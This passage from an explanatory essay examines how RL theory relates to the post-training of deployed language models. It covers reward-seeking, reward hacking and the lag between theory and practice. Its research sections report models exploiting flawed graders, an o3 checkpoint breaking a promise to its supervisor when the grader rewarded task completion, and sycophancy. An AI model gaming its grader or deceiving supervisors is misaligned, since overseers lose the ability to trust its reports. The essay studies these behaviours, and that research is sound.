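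To play such a game optimally, a machine must plan over every reward function it considers possible and everything the person might do. Exact methods work only on small examples. In 2025, Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and others found approximate solutions for a much larger game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build structures in Minecraft. Their method plans ahead using a network that predicts the person's actions and goals. No pipeline described earlier includes such a planner.

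RLHF resembles an assistance game in that the developer learns a reward from human behavior. But policy optimization then treats the estimated reward as the true one, which removes the uncertainty that gives an agent in an assistance game a reason to defer to the human. A chatbot may still learn to ask before acting if raters reward it for asking, but the off-switch theorem doesn't explain that behavior.

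### "Reward is not the optimization target"

All these theorems assume an agent that pursues a reward function. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The argument is about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, so it also applies to GRPO.

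In REINFORCE, reward is a number that multiplies the update, and the policy doesn't need to represent it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The update strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and moving its arm. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, no update has strengthened pressing it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but if by then it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could change what it cares about.

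Turner holds that convergence theorems don't refute this, because they require an agent to explore far more than any real one does. Suppose tampering with the grader earns 100 points, honest work earns at most 1, and the base model tampers once in 10¹² responses. At β = 1, the KL-regularized optimum tampers practically always, since the factor e¹⁰⁰ is far larger than 10¹². But if the base rate doesn't change during training, a run with a billion samples has only about a 0.1% chance of containing even one case of tampering, so it would almost certainly never reinforce tampering.

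A common objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that accompanies reward during training. Evolution, for example, selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly pursue other things.

The essay is closer to labs' actual training than the power-seeking theorem is, because it analyzes the kind of update that labs use. But its argument is informal, and Turner concedes two points directly relevant to language models. Training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, since such thinking helps with all of them, and the essay doesn't analyze what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model.

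### The replies

*When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts an objection to the claim's scope from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program like AlphaZero, which searches for moves that lead to a win, clearly optimizes something close to its reward. Best-of-N also does this in a limited way, because it returns whichever response scores highest. These cases show that the original essay's title is too general, but they don't refute its argument about PPO and GRPO.

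Pretraining raises a more serious problem. Turner writes that an agent would most directly become a reward optimizer if it already made some decisions because of reward and training then reinforced them. A language model's pretraining data includes text about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning, so some of its responses may include reasoning about how to satisfy a grader from the start of reinforcement learning. Such behavior may therefore be rare at the start, rather than absent as it was in the button example.

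*Physics of RL* also finds that, in its toy model, reward-seeking becomes more likely as training covers more diverse tasks. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, and a simplified calculation gives such a line. Suppose each task has its own working skill, which the model uses 5% of the time at first. Reasoning about the grader works equally well on every task but occurs only 0.1% of the time, and everything else fails. Tabular REINFORCE strengthens each working strategy in proportion to how often the model uses it. Only one task reinforces each local skill, while every task reinforces grader reasoning, which has a single shared parameter. Grader reasoning therefore ends up dominating if there are more than 50 tasks, or more than 500 if it starts out ten times rarer.

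This calculation assumes that grader reasoning learned on one task transfers perfectly to the others. A commenter on *Physics of RL* also points out that arithmetic generalizes well without being reward-seeking, so task variety favors every general skill, including the ones developers want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favor equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

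Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its grader, is limited evidence that the model aims at reward, because a model can learn the habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader at all. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four deliberately flawed environments often learned to exploit the flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected, perhaps because Qwen 3 models tended not to carry hacks over from one problem to the next. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss models carried hacks over much more readily. The amount of hacking seems to depend heavily on the starting model, which neither the power-seeking theorem nor Turner's essay takes into account.

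### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and transcripts, some describing a grader that rewards one style of code and others describing users who prefer the opposite style. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is

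grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the opposite − rate of f when these preferences are swapped

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), sets the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law over three neutral choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Telling the model only about the grader would not have worked, because a helpful model might infer that users want the same thing, as the paper reports happened in early tests.

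They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, training 36 copies of each and testing them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in favor of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little. The gap in favor of the grader clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

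A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it then needed to complete the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and leaders who demand honesty, and the other set reversed these roles. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
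|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion. Nearly all of its gap therefore came from the other condition, where it became honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who saw only that condition might have concluded that the model valued keeping promises.

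Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The method was less reliable on a model they had trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

These results weaken Turner's forecast more than Turner's account of the mechanism. If reasoning about graders leads to reward, a policy gradient reinforces it like any other useful computation. The late checkpoint often followed the grader against its developers, a motive the essay treats as secondary at most. But the experiment doesn't show that the model is a reward optimizer as the essay defines one, because the grader's preference coincided with finishing the task in the honesty test, and the model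 could satisfy the grader and still finish the task in the style tests.

The experiment is unusually close to deployed training because the checkpoints come from a production run, but the checkpoints had no safety training and so differ from the o3 that people used. Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and that fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

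### Predicting which traits will spread

If training can produce reward-seeking, developers want to know when it will. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with success. Consider an update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(0.1 × reward) and then normalizes. Suppose 30% of responses have some trait, and their average reward is 0.6, while the average for the others is 0.5. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021, so the trait's share rises by about 0.1 × 0.021 = 0.0021, to 30.2%, even though the reward function has no term for the trait.

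The paper trained a tabular policy with GRPO. As expected, traits became more common if they correlated positively with the quality of an action and rarer if they correlated negatively. The frequency of a trait that no response displayed could not change, which expresses Turner's point about the button mathematically. The paper then tested the equation on small language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, has a similar aim. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several reinforcement learning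 pipelines.

This work starts from the updates that training makes, so it doesn't need to assume an optimal agent, but it can't guarantee where training ends. A covariance measured today predicts the next small step, but it changes as the policy changes, and it can't be measured for a trait that is still too rare to appear in the samples. The prediction about variety also depends on how well updates transfer between tasks, which developers would have to measure in their own models. If that prediction holds, training a separate expert for each domain, as DeepSeek does, should encourage reward-seeking less than one joint stage covering every domain.

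In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on an open model, Olmo 3, by comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not replicate. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the setup was poor, since they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

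## Why the gap persists: incentives, secrecy and computing power

Four possible explanations for why the gap between theorems and the training of deployed models persists are secrecy, the difficulty of the mathematics, the habits of peer reviewers and the shortage of computing power at universities. Because of secrecy, outside researchers can't repeat a training experiment on o3 without OpenAI's help, while anyone with enough computing power can repeat one on Olmo 3, whose developers released the checkpoints. The order in which ideas reached theorists and developers provides a first check on all four explanations.

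### Traffic in both directions

PPO grew out of theoretical work by Kakade and Langford in 2001 and 2002, which showed how to change a policy in steps small enough that each one improves it. Huang and colleagues trace TRPO (2015) and then PPO (2017) directly to those results, though PPO's clipping preserves little of the original guarantee of improvement. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO in 2022, twenty years after the theory.

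DPO moved much faster. Researchers already knew the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective when Rafailov and colleagues turned it into a training loss in 2023. Meta used that loss for Llama 3 a year later, while theorists were still working out how much DPO depends on data coverage and on what the network can represent. Their main results date from 2024 and 2026.

With the Kimi models, practice came before proof. In 2025, Moonshot trained Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 with a loss that amounts to an approximate version of mirror descent, the scheme of repeated small improvements behind reference resets. Other groups, including Ritter and colleagues, soon adapted the loss. Theorists had already studied mirror descent, and Huang and colleagues cite analyses of it in reinforcement learning from 2020 to 2023. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published what they believe is the first proof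 that an algorithm of this kind reaches the best policy. Apart from its assumptions and simpler optimizer, their procedure differs from Moonshot's only in estimating the average reward from different responses than the ones it trains on.

GRPO has a similar history. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and used it for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Later that year, Liu et al. and *A Comedy of Estimators* analyzed its biases, and DeepSeek removed two of them in DeepSeek-V3.2. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the outside analyses prompted these changes or DeepSeek found the problems itself.

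| Idea | Theory | Algorithm | Prominent model | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps small enough to guarantee improvement | 2001–2002 | TRPO 2015, PPO 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Theory, by 13 years |
| Training on the exact KL-regularized solution | Solution known before 2023, limits of DPO studied 2024–2026 | DPO, 2023 | Llama 3, 2024 | The formula, but not the analysis of DPO |
| Clipping the probability ratio | Benefit for sampling proved in 2026 | PPO, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Practice, by 9 years |
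| Group average instead of a critic | Biases analyzed from 2025 | GRPO, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Practice, by about a year |
| Squared-error policy loss | Convergence proof, 2026 | Kimi K1.5, 2025 | Kimi K2, 2025 | Practice, by more than a year |

These are well-documented cases, not a representative sample, so they can't establish a typical lag. In them, developers took formulas from theorists without the conditions attached to them. TRPO's designers replaced a provably safe step with an approximation, PPO's designers replaced that approximation with clipping, and Meta added a term to DPO's loss that moves its optimum. Theorists analyzing GRPO and the Kimi loss kept the formulas but added conditions that the original training runs did not meet. The gap therefore reopens each time one side builds on the other's work.

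### The "alchemy" dispute

Machine-learning researchers argued about this publicly in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi accepted an award at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) for an older paper written with Ben Recht. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) recounts that Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy", a collection of tricks that work well in practice but few people understand.

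Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. His reason was that theorists are drawn to simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also warned that demanding theory can do harm. Researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training them would converge. They turned to methods with proofs, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

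The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers learn what experts know by intuition. Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that by rigor they mostly meant better experiments, of the controlled kind that physicists run. They objected to "because it worked" as a justification, except as a last resort, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

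In one of their examples, adding the same numbers in a different order led to a very different training result. A similar problem now affects reinforcement learning for language models, because the inference and training engines in current pipelines also add numbers in different orders. DeepSeek, Z.ai and others have had to work around it. A controlled experiment could find this problem, even though no theorem about the stated objective would have predicted it.

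In the table, theory sometimes comes before practice and sometimes after it. LeCun's account that theory comes later fits GRPO, the Kimi loss and clipping, but not PPO, whose designers started from a theoretical result that was already more than a decade old.

### How much the mathematics limits

LeCun's remark about simple phenomena is a claim about tractability, and the theorems are good evidence for it, because each step toward realism weakens the result. Huang and colleagues can bound the number of gradient steps that their versions of PPO need when the policy has frozen features. They leave the case of an arbitrary network with clipping to future work, because the clipped objective isn't smooth at the clipping limits.

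However, difficulty alone doesn't explain the timing. The optimization part of Huang and colleagues' proof adapts standard tools for gradient ascent, and a problem with fixed features is about as simple as a problem with shared parameters can be. Earlier theorists could have proved something similar if they had asked the same question. Huang and colleagues write that most earlier guarantees "offer little guidance" for post-training because they don't show how to use a good base model. InstructGPT had made the base model's role plain in 2022, but the first proof for a policy-gradient method that makes the base model central came four years later.

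The gap persists partly because of the problems theorists chose, as well as their difficulty. Theorists inherited a set of standard questions from games and robotics, where an agent begins with no knowledge and has to explore. Answering those questions for human feedback was a natural extension, and safer than looking for a new question. Practical work changed this, as the paper's introduction shows. The paper's central ideas, response coverage and reference resets, come from experiments with repeated sampling and from training recipes such as ProRL's.

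### What reviewers reward

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) offers a less flattering explanation for some of the theory. It uses "mathiness" to mean mathematics that impresses or obscures instead of clarifying. When Lipton was a new doctoral student, an experienced colleague advised adding equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take even hard-to-decipher equations as a sign of depth.

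They are particularly critical of theorems that lend authority to an experimental paper without supporting its main claims. Their examples include one from Steinhardt's own work and the convergence theorem in the 2015 paper that introduced Adam, an optimizer that became a standard choice for training neural networks. The theorem covers convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem, and other researchers later found an error in the proof. The error does not seem to have bothered Adam's users, which suggests that few of them had relied on the theorem.

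This criticism applies better to papers that propose a new training method and attach a proof about a simplified version of it than to most of the theory of RLHF. Zhu and colleagues, Song and colleagues and the others who prove the main results state their assumptions openly, and the theorem is the point of their papers. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or get a system to work. Some results pass this test. For example, Shi and colleagues used their theory to predict that RLHF's advantage over online DPO would grow with the scale of the rewards, and it did.

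Reviewers may shape the literature. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026), a position paper on peer review, lists "no theory" and "needs more experiments" among the stock complaints that careless reviewers attach to any submission. An applied researcher who expects the first complaint has a reason to add whatever theorem is easiest to prove, and a theorist who expects the second has a reason to add a small experiment. These incentives would produce a literature full of theorems about simplified algorithms and experiments on small models, which is roughly what exists. But this is a guess about motives, and the difficulty of analyzing realistic algorithms and the cost of large experiments would produce the same pattern.

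The existing measurements concern workload and noise in peer review. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, according to Zhong, and in 2024 each of its senior area chairs was responsible for about 80 papers. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2014 experiment in which the conference reviewed some papers twice. It indicated that most accepted papers would be rejected if the process ran again, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 75% for the share rejected.

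Such noise makes it risky to spend years on one result. Sodhani and colleagues note that universities and companies hire by counting papers at leading conferences, and that several prominent professors each had more than 80 papers in 2019. A proof about a complete pipeline, with several stages and a changing reward, would take far longer than a proof about one stage but would still count as one paper. The incentive is plausible and probably strong, but none of these works measures whether reviewers favor theorems or prefer realistic theorems to elegant ones. Lipton and Steinhardt label their account of the causes speculation.

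### What companies withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of secrecy in the industry, scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose about their leading model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

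The fall in the average score overstates the change in companies' behavior, because the two editions of the index differ. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several criteria stricter and replaced others. The team also scored DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) for the first time. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the drop. IBM and Writer raised their scores considerably. Still, some of the decline reflects real changes in behavior. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers complained.

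The index has little to do with training algorithms. Three of its 100 points concern methods:

- whether the company discloses all stages of development;
- whether it clearly describes the learning objective of each stage, or at least the nature of the update;
- whether it releases code with which others can train and run the model.

If every company had gone from full marks on these points to none, the average would have fallen by only 3. Even full marks on the first two would not show whether a theorem applies, because a company might earn them by listing its stages and describing each in a sentence, without revealing how it clips, how it estimates the KL penalty or how old its samples are. DeepSeek scored only 32 points, although its reports contain some of the most detailed accounts of reinforcement learning that any leading developer has published, because the index mostly covers other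 things, such as data, energy use and the model's effects on society.

A neighboring category matters more for distillation. One of its four points is for naming the models from which a company derived its own, including any teacher. Stanford CRFM reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of the four. A guarantee about a distilled student depends on its teacher, so outsiders can't tell whether such a guarantee would be relevant to these companies' leading models.

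Startups rarely fill these gaps through journals and conferences. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"), the Chinese journalist 许 (2026) describes a study, led by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis, of all 317 private AI companies that had reached a valuation of $1 billion by 2025. The team counted papers and preprints with a company employee as first or corresponding author. More than half of the companies had none, and the 317 together produced about 0.1% of the AI papers of 2025. OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of the citations, yet only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

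The count overstates the labs' secrecy because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where most disclosures about training appear. It did prompt a more useful explanation of why companies withhold their methods. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, told 许 that a drug company can publish a finding and still profit from it through patents, whereas an AI company gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Google published the architecture behind today's language models in 2017 and patented parts of it, but another researcher observed that nobody pays Google for it.

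Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. A precise description of a good training algorithm would raise the same concern.

Outside evaluators sometimes see more than the public. The independent evaluator METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on internal monitoring results and on a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the report flags. Both reviews concern risk and do not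 directly measure secrecy about algorithms.

Secrecy prevents anyone from applying a theorem to GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a proof needs a specified algorithm and the companies that train these models don't specify theirs. But secrecy doesn't explain well why theorists proved little until 2026 about several public algorithms that large companies used daily. OpenAI described InstructGPT's use of PPO with a KL penalty in 2022, and DeepSeek published GRPO's formula in 2024.

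### What a university can afford to test

Computing power limits experiments more than proofs. Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare reinforcement learning recipes. A university group with one eight-GPU server would need 5.7 years to do the same work. A single 16,000-GPU-hour run from the study would occupy that server for 83 days.

Theorists therefore test their results on much smaller problems. Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, about one two-thousandth the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and Huang and colleagues simulated a single prompt. Such tests can confirm that a mechanism exists, but not that it matters at scale.

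Yet a small group could investigate many of the open questions. For example, nobody has looked for coverage collapse in a language model. A group could train a model with about a billion parameters on a graded reward, save 20 checkpoints and sample 1,000 responses to each of 500 prompts at every checkpoint, for a total of 10 million responses. At 1,000 tokens per response and 5,000 tokens per second on each GPU, the sampling would take about 560 GPU-hours, or three days on the eight-GPU server. Training would add to this, but the total would still be well within an academic budget. Some research needs even less computing power. Liu and colleagues found the undocumented division by length in five PPO implementations by reading the code.

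Researchers may be in shorter supply than computing power. Sodhani and colleagues give three reasons why researchers leave universities: industry's much higher salaries, the time that grant applications and teaching take away from research, and rules that make it hard to advise companies on the side. They don't list a lack of computing power, but they were writing in 2019, before training costs rose so steeply. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, argues that the labs are still drawing professors and students away, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. A theorist who joins a lab learns how it trains its models, but may no longer be free to publish theorems about that training.

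The shortage of computing power could also lead more academics to work on theory, since a proof doesn't require GPUs. That would increase the amount of theory without making it more realistic. No survey or funding data cited here separates this effect from ordinary interest in mathematics.

### The case for leaving the gap open

Some of the gap between theory and practice is deliberate, because a simple model can isolate one cause and realistic detail would defeat that purpose. If Huang and colleagues had demonstrated coverage collapse in a real network, a reader could have blamed the optimizer, the batch size or the reward model. Rahimi and Recht asked for "simple theorems" of this kind. It is a mistake to treat such a theorem as a guarantee about a product, but the researchers who prove these theorems seldom do so.

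Developers also have little commercial reason to wait for theory. If Meta had held DPO back until Shi and colleagues worked out when it matches two-stage RLHF, Llama 3 would have come out about two years late, or without DPO. Meta instead compared the two methods directly. Lipton and Steinhardt report that readers of their drafts made a similar argument, that noisy gradient steps often reach a good solution faster than exact ones and research might work the same way. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the 2012 paper behind the breakthrough in image recognition combined several techniques without testing them separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the tests might not have been worth waiting for.

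Adopting a remedy from theory can also take more work than it appears to. Rahimi and Recht observed that practitioners adjust their networks until the usual optimizer can train them, so a better optimizer may give worse results on those networks. Developers presumably adapt their post-training recipes to the recipes' flaws in a similar way. A lab that replaced its KL penalty with the chi-squared version, for instance, might have to retune the rest of its recipe before seeing any gain. This may partly explain why the developers that disclose their methods don't report using pessimistic rewards, even though the theory in their favor is among the strongest in the field.

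These arguments work best where a developer can see whether a method succeeded. Telescopes and steam engines were useful before anyone understood them, partly because their users could tell when they failed. A benchmark with a few thousand questions is enough to tell whether one optimizer beats another. Rare failures require far more testing. To conclude with 95% confidence that a model does serious harm in fewer than one in a million responses, a tester would need about three million responses without a failure. The prompts would have to resemble those the model will receive in use, and the tester would need a reliable way to recognize harm in each response. An explanation of what training does is more useful for failures that testing would miss, although existing theorems about average reward don't provide one.

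### Remedies and their results

Reformers have tried to change what conferences reward. Participants at the workshop that Sodhani and colleagues describe proposed retrospectives, in which authors reconsider their own papers, special tracks for analyses of existing work, and prizes for the best discussion of limitations. They also foresaw problems, such as authors doing the bare minimum when forced to write a retrospective. Seven years later, Zhong still finds that reviewers face few consequences for careless work. In 2025, CVPR, a leading conference, rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers because reviewers connected with them had neglected their duties. Zhong considers this penalty too blunt and proposes points that reviewers could earn and spend across conferences. Nobody has shown that any of these measures brought theory closer to practice, and most were meant to improve papers in general.

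Public scoring increased disclosure for a time. When the transparency index team began asking companies for reports in 2024, the companies it scored disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 points each, according to Wan and colleagues. In 2025, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, as Stanford CRFM notes. California and the European Union have since made some disclosures compulsory, but Stanford HAI describes these laws as covering the risks of advanced models, so they may not require companies to disclose the details of an optimizer.

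Publishing the algorithm has helped more. Within two years of Moonshot publishing its loss function, theorists had proved convergence for a closely related one, and other groups had built on Moonshot's. The complete release of Olmo 3 included every intermediate checkpoint and preference pair, which let Blank and colleagues trace most of the model's sycophancy to one part of its preference data. With only the final weights, they could have measured the sycophancy but not found its source. No theorem covers Olmo 3's full sequence of training stages, so openness has so far helped experimenters more than theorists.

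Joint work between companies and outsiders has produced some of the results closest to deployed training. Researchers at Harvard, the University of Illinois, the University of California, San Diego, and Microsoft Research wrote the proof about the Kimi loss. Apollo Research could measure reward-seeking during a production run only because OpenAI supplied checkpoints of o3. Two examples don't prove that collaboration led to these results, since strong researchers may be more likely to find such partners. When a company supplies checkpoints, it also decides which ones the outsiders see, and Reuters' reporting suggests that it may want a say in what they publish.
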